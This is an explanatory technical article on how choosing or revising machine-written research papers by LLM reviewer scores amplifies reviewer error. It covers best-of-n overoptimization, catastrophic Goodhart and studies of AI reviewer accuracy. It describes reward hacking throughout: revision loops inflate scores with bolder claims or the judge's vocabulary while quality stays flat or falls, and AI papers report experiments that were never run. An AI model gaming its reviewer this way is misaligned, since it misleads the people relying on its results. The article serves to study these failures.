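|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout | Keeps rising | Makes independent, normal errors |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls near the top | Peaks, then falls | Misses a rare flaw that makes results look impressive |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises near the top | Falls, then rises | Prefers polished minor work to plain good work, but recognises the very best |
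| Immediate decline | Falls throughout | Falls from the start | Consistently rewards overclaiming |

On a curve that peaks, the hacking threshold is the candidate count beyond which quality declines even though scores keep rising. It marks the start of overoptimization. For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues locate it where

∫ q(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

The left-hand side is the rate at which the winner's expected quality changes with n. The factor 1 + n·ln u is negative for ranks below about u = 1 − 1/n and positive for ranks above it. A slight increase in n therefore makes the winner less likely to come from the ranks below that point and more likely to come from those above. Expected quality stops rising when the drafts above that point are no better, on balance, than the drafts below.

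A small example from Wahi has an easily calculated threshold. A generator produces five outputs, and the reviewer ranks them in the order shown.

| Output | Probability | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| c | 16% | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| e | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.1 |

The reviewer ranks the three common outputs correctly but overrates the two rare ones. The average quality of the selected output is 0.31 with one candidate and peaks at 0.68 with eight, when c is selected most often. With a hundred candidates it falls to 0.29, slightly worse than with no selection, and it then approaches 0.10, the quality of e. The average score keeps rising, from 0.30 with one candidate to 0.78 with eight and 0.95 with a hundred, so a user who saw only the scores would not know that quality had fallen.

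The theorem of Khalaf and colleagues is too broad as stated, because the winner's average quality can change direction more than once as the number of drafts grows. Suppose a draft at rank u has quality 36u − 64u² + 33u³, which stays between 0 and 6.3. The winner's average quality is 4.92 with one draft and 5.20 with two. It falls to 4.77 with twelve, then rises towards 5 as more are added.

Gui and colleagues prove a version that covers such cases, showing that the winner's quality changes direction no more often than q(u) does. The four curves therefore cover every case in which quality changes direction at most once between the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring drafts. Even then, the winner's quality may not follow every change of direction in q(u) as the pool grows. If quality peaks among drafts with low scores, the winner's quality can fall as soon as there is a second candidate,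 because picking the higher-scoring of two drafts already favours the higher ranks.

To calculate the threshold, developers need to know the true quality of a sample of drafts, including drafts from the top of the ranking. They can measure this for code with reliable tests. For research papers, they would have to use a proxy, and if it missed the same flaws as the reviewer, they would set the threshold too high or fail to find one.

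### When extreme scores stop being informative

The normal model also assumes that errors quickly become rarer as they get larger. This matters because a very high score can come from a good draft with a large error or from a bad draft with an even larger one.

Suppose good drafts have a quality of 1, bad drafts have a quality of 0, and both are equally common. A draft that scores 5 is then either good with an error of 4 or bad with an error of 5. The table shows how many times more likely the draft is to be good than bad under three error distributions, each with a scale of 1.

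| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | about 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

When error is normally distributed, a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality. Under a Laplace distribution, each extra point of error is rarer by the same factor, so all scores above 1 are equally strong evidence. The Student-t distribution is heavy-tailed, which means the chance of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as that size increases. An error of 10 is therefore not much rarer than an error of 9, and an extreme score is almost no evidence of the draft's quality.

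Gui and colleagues apply this to best-of-n when quality has a maximum and error is independent of quality. With normal error, the winner's quality rises towards the maximum as n grows. With Laplace error, it levels off between the average quality of unselected drafts and the maximum. With heavy-tailed error, it ends up back at that average, so if any pool size beats a random pick, some finite pool size is best.

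It can take many candidates for quality to return to average. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality clearly began to fall for Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees mean heavier tails. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory predicts that it eventually falls.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves similar results for a threshold, which in a research system would be a gate that keeps every draft above a given score. If error is independent of quality and heavy-tailed, with a sufficiently heavier tail than quality has, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected quality of the drafts that pass back to the unselected average. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.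 If error is independent of quality and its tail shrinks fast enough, as a normal tail does, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit as the threshold rises.

A ten-point scale doesn't remove the problem for best-of-n. It prevents errors of 50 points, but a reviewer that converts its impressions to the scale without changing their order still picks the same winner. If many drafts get the top score, the winner is picked from among them at random or by a tie-breaking rule.

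Reviewer error that is independent of a draft's quality can erase the benefit of selection, but it can't make the eventual result worse than a random pick. That can happen only if the error depends on quality, as it does with the rare flaw or when the reviewer is merely less consistent on bad drafts. Gui and colleagues prove that if error is normally distributed but its spread is widest for drafts of a particular quality, the winner's quality approaches that level as the pool grows.

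For example, suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 on good drafts and 2 on bad ones, with the same qualities of 1 and 0 as before. A draft that scores 2 is twice as likely to be good as bad. A draft that scores 5 is about 65 times as likely to be bad as good, because errors large enough to produce that score are much rarer on good drafts. The reviewer's errors average zero on both kinds of draft, so it isn't biased towards bad ones. If muddled papers get more erratic reviews than clear ones, choosing the top score from a large enough pool could favour muddled papers.

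Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. This suggests light-tailed error, but the models scored short texts and random strings of tokens, so the finding may not carry over to an LLM reviewer that reads whole papers. Light tails would not be enough in any case. Error and quality are probably not independent in practice, as Kwa and colleagues point out, and every error in the rare-flaw example is light-tailed.

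All these results assume that the candidates are independent draws from one distribution. Drafts from one research system may share code, data and a literature search. If a bug in the shared code invalidates the findings, every draft has it, so producing more drafts does not change the risk of selecting a flawed one. A larger pool raises the risk only from flaws that arise separately in individual drafts. Tree search and repeated revision depart further from the assumption, since each new candidate starts from an earlier winner. Wachi and colleagues explicitly exclude tree search from their theorems.

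## What theory predicts for deeper search, retries and revision

A given number of reviews can raise scores much more when each new candidate starts from an earlier winner than when the reviewer chooses once from a large pool. The worked figures here are derived from stated assumptions, not measured in research systems. The closest published analyses cover related problems, such as breeding, machine-learning competitions and step-by-step text generation.

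### Twenty reviews, spent two ways

Suppose a system can run twenty reviews. It could write twenty independent drafts and keep the best, or it could work in four rounds, writing five drafts in the first and five revisions of the previous round's best in each later one.

In the normal model, the best of twenty drafts scores 1.87 standard deviations above average, and the best of five scores 1.16 above. Four rounds of best-of-five also use twenty drafts, but they gain 4 × 1.163 = 4.65 standard deviations. Matching that gain in one step would take roughly 350,000 independent drafts.

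The figure of 4.65 assumes that the revisions in each round differ from one another as much as independent drafts do, and that each revision inherits the features that gave its parent a high score. It also assumes, for now, that the reviewer gives a paper the same score on every reading.

Many revisions change only a few paragraphs, so they do not meet the first condition. If revisions vary half as much as independent drafts, the four rounds gain 2.91 standard deviations. If they vary a fifth as much, the gain is 1.86, about the same as from the flat pool. With less variation than that, the flat pool does better. Narrowing down the same twenty drafts in four stages adds no variation, so it cannot beat picking the best of the twenty.

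The second condition fails if the system rewrites the paper from scratch each time. The final lead is then only the 1.16 from the last round. If half of the lead carries over through each rewrite, the final lead is 2.18.

Breeders have long used a similar calculation. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* gives the breeder's equation, in which the offspring's gain equals the selected parents' lead over the population average multiplied by heritability, the share of the variation that parents pass on. To predict many generations ahead, breeders usually assume that infinitely many genes each have a tiny effect, so selection barely depletes the variation. The article calls this assumption practical but biologically unrealistic. A paper also has a limited number of changes that can still raise its score, so later rounds of revision will probably gain less than earlier ones.

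### What a revised paper inherits

In breeding, offspring don't inherit the part of their parents' traits that is due to chance. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* splits an observed trait into an inherited part and an "environment" part, which covers any source of noise. A reviewer's score for a paper splits in a similar way, but the inherited part includes more than quality. A revision that keeps its parent's text and experiments also keeps any flaw in them that the reviewer always misses. Only the random part of the reviewer's error changes when it reads the new version.

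Suppose quality accounts for 25% of the variance in scores, persistent error for 50% and review noise for 25%, and that all three are independent and normal. Each round adds fresh variation of the same size. The table gives the average result in standard deviations of the score.

| | Best of 20 drafts | Four rounds of best-of-five |
|---|---|---|
| Score above average | 1.87 | 3.78 |
| Part due to quality | 0.47 | 1.16 |
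| Part due to persistent error | 0.93 | 2.33 |
| Part due to review noise | 0.47 | 0.29 |

The deeper search produces the better paper, with more than twice the gain in quality, but it also inflates the score more (2.62 against 1.40). Nearly all of that inflation is persistent error built up over four rounds, whereas the noise comes only from the last round.

This makes a second review by the same reviewer misleading. When the reviewer scores the winners again, the flat pool's winner loses a quarter of its lead on average, while the deeper search's winner loses only 8%. A developer might take the more stable score as a sign of accuracy, although the deeper search's winner is more overrated.

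Deeper search can also make serious flaws hard to remove. In the earlier example, testing a classifier on its training images raises a draft's score by four standard deviations. If each new candidate has a 1% chance of introducing this flaw, the chance that it appears among twenty candidates is 18% in either procedure. But in the deeper search, every later version builds on the flawed one. A revision that corrected the test would score four standard deviations lower, so it would almost never win its round.

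### How small errors compound

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that errors can build up even when a model judges each partial result almost correctly. They study text generation in which a verifier scores partial outputs and the system samples each next step in proportion to those scores. In their example, the letters "a" and "b" are equally good at every step, but the verifier slightly overrates any partial text that ends in "a".

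With an overrating of 10%, the system picks option a 52% of the time instead of 50%. This hardly matters over four steps, but over 400 steps the average number of a's is about one standard deviation too high. In general, with an overrating of ε and H steps, the distance between the system's outputs and the correct distribution grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it is near its maximum. A system that always kept the top-scoring option would choose a every time, however small the overrating.

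Rohatgi and colleagues show that backtracking, which lets the system undo earlier steps at random, prevents this build-up for a broad class of verifier errors. Their method corrects for bad scores on partial outputs but still depends on the scores of finished ones, so it would not correct for an LLM reviewer that overrates finished papers.

Machine-learning competitions match the contrast between breadth and depth more closely. Participants on sites such as Kaggle repeatedly submit predictions, and the site scores them against hidden labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) compares the errors in those scores for k submissions and n hidden labels. The largest error grows roughly as √(log k / n) if participants fix all their submissions in advance, but it can grow much faster, as √(k/n), if they use earlier scores to build later submissions.

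Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with a simple attack. A participant submits random guesses, keeps those that score no worse than chance, and combines them by majority vote. The kept guesses match the hidden labels slightly too well by luck, and the vote adds up these small advantages. In their simulation, the combined submission appeared to beat chance on the 4,000 labels used for scoring but did no better than chance on another 8,000.

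In contrast, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting among real participants in a Kaggle contest with 1,785 usable submissions. They suggest that participants may use the scores mainly to check whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best, which reveals little about the hidden labels. They also prove that a leaderboard that reports only clear improvements keeps the error small, even when participants try to exploit it. A research system that accepts every tiny rise in score lacks this protection. The comparison is also limited because fresh labels expose a lucky submission, but sending a paper back to the same reviewer doesn't expose that reviewer's persistent errors.

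Deeper search can also fail by discarding good work. If a reviewer has a 95% chance of keeping at least one promising branch at each step, and the steps are independent, a promising branch survives four steps 81% of the time and ten steps only 60%.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, observed this with 7-billion-parameter models. They compared step-by-step search, in which a verifier prunes partial solutions, with sampling many complete solutions. They counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was correct. On the MATH benchmark, one kind of verifier-guided search was ahead with a single solution, but sampling overtook it at four solutions and led by about 20 percentage points at 32. In at least 77% of the failed searches, the verifier had pruned a promising partial solution. Search generally fell further behind on harder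 problems, where good paths are rarer. Because any correct solution counted, the comparison shows what pruning loses but not whether a reviewer could have picked the right answer from the larger sample.

### Gates and retries

The error rates that Yamada and colleagues report for their Automated Reviewer provide a realistic example of a gate. Measured against conference decisions, it accepts 45% of bad papers and rejects 17% of good ones. If a system produces 1,000 papers and 5% are good, the gate accepts about 42 of the 50 good papers and 428 of the 950 bad ones, so about 9% of the accepted papers are good.

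The share of survivors that are good depends heavily on the share of papers that were good at the start. If 35% of the papers were good, half of the survivors would be good, but if 1% were good, 2% of the survivors would be. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) likewise derives that, for a verifier that passes every correct answer, false positives make up a larger share of the answers that pass when correct answers are rarer.

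A system can combine several reviews in different ways. In the table, "independent" means that an error in one review of a paper does not change the chance of an error in another, and "identical" means that all reviews of a paper reach the same verdict.

| Rule | Good papers accepted | Bad papers accepted | Good share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 83% | 45% | 9% |
| Three independent reviews, all must accept | 57% | 9% | 25% |
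| Three identical reviews, all must accept | 83% | 45% | 9% |
| Majority of three independent reviews | 92% | 43% | 10% |
| Up to five independent tries, one acceptance is enough | over 99% | 95% | 5% |
| Up to five identical tries, one acceptance is enough | 83% | 45% | 9% |

Three independent gates nearly triple the share of good papers among those that pass, but they also reject 43% of the good papers. If all three gates make the same errors, the second and third have no further effect.

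With resubmission, independent reviewer errors hurt rather than help. If the errors are independent on each try, a bad paper has five chances to get a lucky review, and the share of good papers among those that pass falls back to about what it was before any review. If the errors are identical, resubmitting an unchanged paper achieves nothing. A loop that revises until the score passes a threshold, as in ResearchArena, is close to plain resubmission if the revisions change only the wording. If they fix real flaws, the paper that passes is better than the one first rejected, and these figures no longer apply.

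Writing a new paper after each rejection gives a different result. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a correct output when a system generates N candidates and picks at random from those the verifier accepts. If a is the chance that a candidate is both good and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all, the result is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

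The first factor, a/s, is the upper limit on the chance of ending up with a good paper, and the second is the chance that the gate accepts at least one candidate. With the example's error rates, the chance of ending up with a good paper is 4.2% for one candidate and 8.5% for five, and it never exceeds 8.9%. Adding candidates makes it more likely that at least one passes, but it doesn't improve the average quality of those that do.

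The ceiling varies with task difficulty, so false positives can become more common as a system keeps trying. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this in coding tasks. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and accepted answers to the hard tasks that remained were more likely to be wrong. When wrong answers were penalized, further attempts eventually did more harm than good. A research system that retries each question until a paper on it passes would spend most of its retries on the questions it handles worst.

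Real reviews of the same paper are correlated but not identical, so Iyengar gives each candidate its own fixed probability of acceptance across repeated reviews. If some bad papers fool the reviewer most of the time, a majority vote will almost always accept them. Adding votes lowers the ceiling when it raises the acceptance rate of bad candidates by a larger factor than that of good ones.

For example, suppose that 60% of bad papers each have a 75% chance of acceptance and the other 40% have no chance, so the average is again 45%. Every good paper has an 83% chance. With very many reviews, a majority vote accepts all the good papers and 60% of the bad ones. The share of good papers among those accepted falls from 8.9% with a single review to 8.1%. Iyengar found that real LLM judges met this condition on one set of mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions. On the mathematics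 problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

With separate cut-offs for novelty, soundness and clarity, a paper that narrowly misses one fails however well it does on the others. Breeders have compared this approach with ranking candidates on one weighted combination of traits. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* (Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa, 2022) reports that the combined index gave a larger gain than culling on one trait after another, under conditions such as normality.

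### Filtering and guided revision

Filtering can return only what the generator produces. As the previous section showed, picking the best of n drafts makes any particular draft at most n times as likely to be returned as it would be if the generator wrote only one. If the generator writes a certain kind of paper once in ten billion drafts, a pool of a thousand will almost certainly contain none.

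Revision can reach such a paper in a few steps. Suppose a reviewer rewards ten features, such as an extra dataset, a bolder abstract or a particular kind of plot, and each appears in an independent draft with a probability of 10%. Only one draft in ten billion has all ten. If the system instead starts with a draft that has none, adds one of the ten at random in each revision and keeps any change that raises the score, it needs 29 reviews on average to collect them all. If the reviewer also names a missing feature each time, the system needs ten. Both counts assume that adding one feature never disturbs another.

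Most of that difference comes from inheritance, and the rest comes from the critique. With a critique, the system can identify the next change that will work, instead of only learning from a score whether the last one did. These effects occur whether or not the ten features improve the research.

Wahi similarly compares selection with revising persistent prompts, the standing instructions a model follows on every task. Limiting the length of an edit doesn't limit its effect, since one new line can change every output. In one case Wahi reports, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the model's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

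Revision can be safer than filtering. Wahi applied a restricted stand-in for prompt revision to the five-output example from the previous section, in which the reviewer overrates two rare outputs. The restricted revision ended with an average quality of 0.60, while best-of-n fell towards 0.10, because the restriction kept the revised model from concentrating on the rarest output. With a different reviewer, which overrated the most common output, also the worst, the same revision cut quality from 0.31 to 0.04. Limiting how far a revision can go therefore protects only against reviewer errors on unusual papers.

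### When a critique improves the research

Critiques also lead to real repairs. A reviewer that asks for a missing control experiment directs the system to a better paper, one that random redrafting might never produce. Vats and colleagues' count of resolved weaknesses suggests that such repairs are common when the system can change code and run experiments.

Whether revision improves a paper or only inflates its score depends on the average change in target quality per point of score gained, taken over the revisions that the system accepts. If this ratio is 1, quality rises as much as the score. Between 0 and 1, the paper improves, but by less than its score suggests. At 0, the score rises with no improvement in quality, and below 0, the revisions make the paper worse.

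In the normal model, the ratio for a single choice among independent drafts is r², where r is the correlation between score and quality. In a revision loop, the ratio depends on which changes the critiques prompt. With the same mediocre r, a reviewer could have a ratio near 1 if its critiques mostly led to important missing experiments being added, or 0 if they mostly led to more confident wording.

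The ratio can also change from round to round. Suppose a draft has a score of 5 and a quality of 5, and the reviewer's critique lists eight changes. Four are real repairs, each adding half a point to both score and quality. The other four are bolder claims, each adding half a point to the score but lowering quality by a tenth of a point.

| Changes made so far | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
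| The four repairs | 7 | 7 |
| The four bolder claims | 7 | 4.6 |
| All eight | 9 | 6.6 |

After four changes, the guiding reviewer gives the paper a 7 in either order, so a system relying only on that reviewer's scores can't tell the improved paper from the damaged one. Rewording a claim takes much less work than running an experiment, so a system with limited resources has a reason to start with the wording. If it starts with the repairs instead, quality peaks after four rounds and then declines while the score keeps rising.

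In practice, repeated revision can lower or raise human ratings. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an essay-editing experiment in which the same model served as author and judge. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, human ratings fell in the last round, although the judge's scores stayed high. With GPT-4, human ratings rose in the later rounds.

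## How accurate AI reviewers are when nothing is optimized against them

Several studies have measured the errors that selection can amplify, using ordinary conference and journal papers that nobody had revised to get a better review from the AI being tested. Most compare the AI reviewer's verdicts or scores with human ones.

### The Automated Reviewer against conference decisions

Yamada and colleagues tested their Automated Reviewer on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, and on a second set from 2025, after its model's training cutoff. Their human benchmark was the NeurIPS 2021 consistency experiment, in which two committees independently reviewed about 10% of the conference's submissions. They treated one committee's decisions as correct and counted the other's disagreements as errors.

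The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the AI reviewer accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of accepted papers that it rejects. The last column applies these rates to the pool from the previous section, where 5% of papers are good.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Good share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 13% |
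| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 9% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. On the older ICLR papers, the Automated Reviewer got 83% of the accepted papers and 55% of the rejected ones right. The second NeurIPS committee, compared with the first committee's decisions, got 48% and 83%. The averages are close, but the Automated Reviewer had a higher error rate on rejected papers, while the committee had a higher error rate on accepted ones.

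Part of the reason is that a conference has limited space. The second committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, so it could not make many false acceptances. The Automated Reviewer has no quota, and its error rates imply that it accepted about 58% of the older ICLR papers, while the conference had accepted 35%.

When a reviewer is used as a filter, accepting a bad draft is usually a worse error than rejecting a good one. The system can replace a rejected draft with some extra work, but later work will build on a bad draft that passes. And when most candidates are bad, the false positive rate applies to most of the pool.

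Changing the prompt can lower one error rate while raising the other. In a separate test, Yamada and colleagues had the same model write single reviews, with and without an instruction to reject when uncertain. The instruction lowered the false positive rate from 0.45 to 0.18 and raised the false negative rate from 0.15 to 0.41. They saw no meaningful improvement, which is fair if the goal is balanced accuracy. But in the pool where 5% of papers are good, the stricter prompt would raise the share of good papers among those that pass review from 9% to 15%.

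When the prompt instead told the reviewer to accept if uncertain, the false positive rate was 0.88. GPT-4o with the standard prompt had a false positive rate of 0.03 but rejected 88% of the papers that had been accepted. A developer who changes the model or the prompt therefore needs to measure the error rates again.

### Scores that change from run to run

Hatzel and colleagues tested six models with five prompts on 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the main computational linguistics conferences. They ran the four open-weight models three times with each prompt. The three runs did not all give the same score for 40.5% of papers, and this review noise was more than half a point on a five-point scale for 22.1%.

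The noise in individual scores barely showed in the averages. A model's average error over the whole set changed by only about 0.02 points from run to run, so a developer who checks only that a benchmark result is repeatable could miss the noise. It still matters for a system that selects papers, because such a system acts on individual scores.

Using five reviews instead of one lowered the Automated Reviewer's false negative rate from 0.15 to 0.09 and its false positive rate from 0.45 to 0.42. Even if every error were independent, a majority vote of five would only lower a false positive rate of 0.45 to 0.41, so the small fall doesn't show that most false positives recur from review to review. The same calculation for false negatives gives 0.03, so some of those errors probably do recur. Both rates have wide margins of error.

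In the tests by Hatzel and colleagues, changing the prompt mattered more than running the model again. It shifted a model's average error by up to about 0.25 points, and no prompt worked best for every model. An automated system normally keeps one prompt, so any error due to the prompt persists.

### Scores that are consistently too high

Hatzel and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each model's score for a paper with the average human score. The best combination of model and prompt was off by 0.65 points on average, while giving every paper a 2.5 would have been off by 0.68. Selection also lowers the 0.65 figure, because it is the best result among the prompts that correlated most closely with human scores. Averaged over all five prompts, even the most accurate model did worse than the constant guess, with an error of 0.74 points.

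Best-of-n depends on ranking papers, though, which a constant guess can't do. The models did better at this. Averaged over prompts, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.17 to 0.28, compared with 0.26 between human reviewers of the same paper. But the comparison favours the models, because each model's score was compared with whichever human score was closest to it.

Other studies find that models score too high overall. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), most models gave scores 3 to 5 points higher than human reviewers did. The models also reported confidence of 8 to 9 out of 10 regardless of how far off their scores were, so a system could not use this confidence to identify unreliable scores.

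AI reviewers seem to overrate weak papers more than strong ones. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared GPT-5-mini with human reviewers on 1,441 conference papers and found that the model overrated the weaker papers but came closer to human scores on the stronger ones.

Some of this pattern would appear with any second reviewer. A paper with a low human score may be weak, or it may have had an unlucky review, so a new reviewer will tend to rate it higher. A new reviewer should likewise rate the top papers lower than the first reviewer did. A model that stays close to the human scores on strong papers probably combines this effect with a general tendency to score high.

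Several different models persistently overrate weak papers, so the error is at least partly shared. It narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad papers, which makes it easier for noise in the reviews to reverse their order.

### Whether models favour text by models

In *LLM-REVal*'s simulation, LLM reviewers accepted 78% of LLM-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. Either the reviewers prefer writing like their own, which would be a persistent error that many models share, or the LLM-written papers were better by the reviewers' criteria.

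In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for such a preference in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a language model, and counted a text as LLM-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. The table gives average ratings from ICLR in 2024 and 2025.

| | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
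|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews were kinder both to LLM-assisted papers and to other papers, but especially to the LLM-assisted ones. This extra kindness seems to reflect paper quality rather than favouritism, because LLM-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general and more of the LLM-assisted papers were weak. Sharma and colleagues found that the extra kindness remained when they adjusted for research area, but not when they controlled for the quality of the papers.

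This doesn't settle the question for automated research, because most of the LLM-assisted papers were presumably human research with some model-written prose, and a person submitted each review. When Sharma and colleagues generated reviews entirely with an LLM, the ratings fell in such a narrow range that they failed to separate good papers from bad. People who used an LLM to help with their reviews were much less lenient than the LLM alone, and an automated system has no person to correct it. If most of its drafts are weak, leniency towards weak papers could do more harm than a preference for machine prose, which would raise the scores of all its drafts together.

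### Reviewers that agree too much

Adding a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR submissions and compared the models' scores with those of human reviewers.

| Pair of reviewers | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|
| Two humans | 0.14 |
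| GPT-5.1 and a human | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a human | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 |

The models agreed with each other much more than people did. That alone doesn't show shared error, because two very accurate reviewers would also agree. A simple model can help to separate the two explanations. Suppose that each score is quality plus an error, and that no two reviewers' errors are related. The correlation between two reviewers is then the product of their correlations with quality:

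corr(A, B) = corr(A, quality) · corr(B, quality).

If two equally good human reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.14, each reviewer's scores must have a correlation of about 0.37 with quality. Given the observed correlations with human scores, the correlation with quality must then be 0.70 for GPT-5.1 and 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If quality were all the two models' scores had in common, their correlation with each other would be 0.70 × 0.32, or about 0.23. It was 0.49, so the models seem to share something beyond the quality that human reviewers recognise.

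What they have in common could be shared error or some real aspect of quality that people overlook. The sample is also only 60 papers, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.49 correlation runs from about 0.27 to 0.66, and the estimate of 0.23 is rough too. But the organisers of Agents4Science found nearly the same average correlation, 0.48, among their LLM reviewers.

The text of the reviews was also repetitive. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas no phrase of similar length appeared in even 1% of human reviews. Questions that fit almost any paper do little to help readers judge which paper is better. Baumann and colleagues used a single prompt, which probably made the reviews more alike. Among the 75,800 reviews that ICLR 2026 received, those that a detector labelled as fully AI-generated were only slightly more similar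 to one another than the rest.

### Judging the criticisms themselves

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers that later appeared in *Nature* or a related journal. The AI reviewers could open each paper's supplementary files and code. In a molecular simulation paper, one found that the code passed a matrix to a solver without checking for a condition that would make the solver crash.

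The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Kim and colleagues allowed them at most five criticisms per paper, which may have helped by keeping out minor points. Most of their mistakes came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of material in long papers and supplements, or exaggerating small issues. These errors seem persistent, but each model reviewed each paper only once, so the study can't distinguish persistent errors from noise.

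About one in six of the AI reviewers' criticisms was wrong, and a self-review loop might act on such errors. The study doesn't show how often the reviewers would accept a bad paper, because every paper in it was good enough to be published eventually and the scientists rated the reviewers' criticisms, not their verdicts.

Kim and colleagues also found that AI reviewers made the same criticisms as each other more often than human reviewers did. When they paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers, 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two humans. Review length exaggerates this gap, because human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms and AI reviews 4.2, and longer reviews produce more unrelated pairs. Allowing for length, the overlap between AI reviewers was still about three times as high, with each AI criticism having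 roughly 0.9 matches in another AI's review and each human criticism roughly 0.3 in another human's.

Together, the three AI reviewers raised 59% of the human criticisms that the scientists had judged correct, significant and well supported. The other 41% may include problems that all three tend to miss, as well as points they left out because of the five-item limit. A panel of AI reviewers would therefore protect a system less than the number of reviewers suggests.

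### How much human scores can prove

One objection to these comparisons is that human scores are a poor measure of quality. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and the 2014 experiment gave almost the same result. So when a model's scores differ from human scores, the human scores might be the ones that are wrong.

Low correlations with human scores can understate how accurate an AI reviewer is. In the sample of 60 ICLR papers, even a reviewer that measured quality perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.37 with a single human score, so a model with a correlation of 0.26 is doing better than it appears.

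But random human errors can't explain every finding. They largely cancel over hundreds of papers, so they wouldn't make models' scores several points higher on average. They also wouldn't make two models agree with each other. Averaging several people's scores also reduces the error. In the simple model above, the average of three human scores has a correlation of 0.57 with quality, compared with 0.37 for one score.

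Baumann and colleagues similarly argue that human reviewers' errors partly cancel because the reviewers have different expertise, while AI reviewers trained on similar data are likely to err together. On 8,015 ICLR papers that had both human and AI reviews, they found that the average human score predicted the final decision better than the average AI score. When an accepted paper was compared with a rejected one, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper 82% of the time, and the average AI score was higher for it 71% of the time. The human scores had an advantage, though, because the people making the decisions had read them.

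Errors that human reviewers share are a harder problem. If reviewers all undervalue unfashionable topics, a model that copies this preference will look more accurate than one that doesn't. Expert judgements of individual criticisms avoid some of this problem, but they are noisy too. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists judging the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct.

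### The top of a machine-made pool

A developer can't infer how a reviewer ranks the top of a machine-made pool from its average accuracy on human papers. One reason is that the highest-scoring papers barely affect the average. Suppose that, among the 1,000 older ICLR papers, the Automated Reviewer gave its ten highest scores to papers that ICLR had rejected and that it would otherwise have turned down too. Its false positive rate would rise by 1.5 percentage points and its balanced accuracy would fall by less than one point, well within the reported margin of four. Yet a system that picked the highest-scoring paper from a large enough pool of similar papers would nearly always choose a bad one.

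Human submissions also vary in ways that drafts from one system may not. With the best prompt for each group, GPT-5.4's scores correlated with human scores at 0.38 across all the papers Hatzel and colleagues tested, but at 0.32 among accepted papers and 0.27 among rejected ones. Some of the overall correlation therefore comes from telling the two groups apart. The rejected papers were much shorter on average, which may have made that easier. Reviewers can't use length as a clue when a system writes every draft to the same template and length.

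AI-generated papers can contain flaws that are rare in conference submissions, such as results from experiments that were never run. In tests, AI reviewers have accepted fabricated papers at high rates. A validation set with few such papers gives little information about how often a reviewer would miss them.

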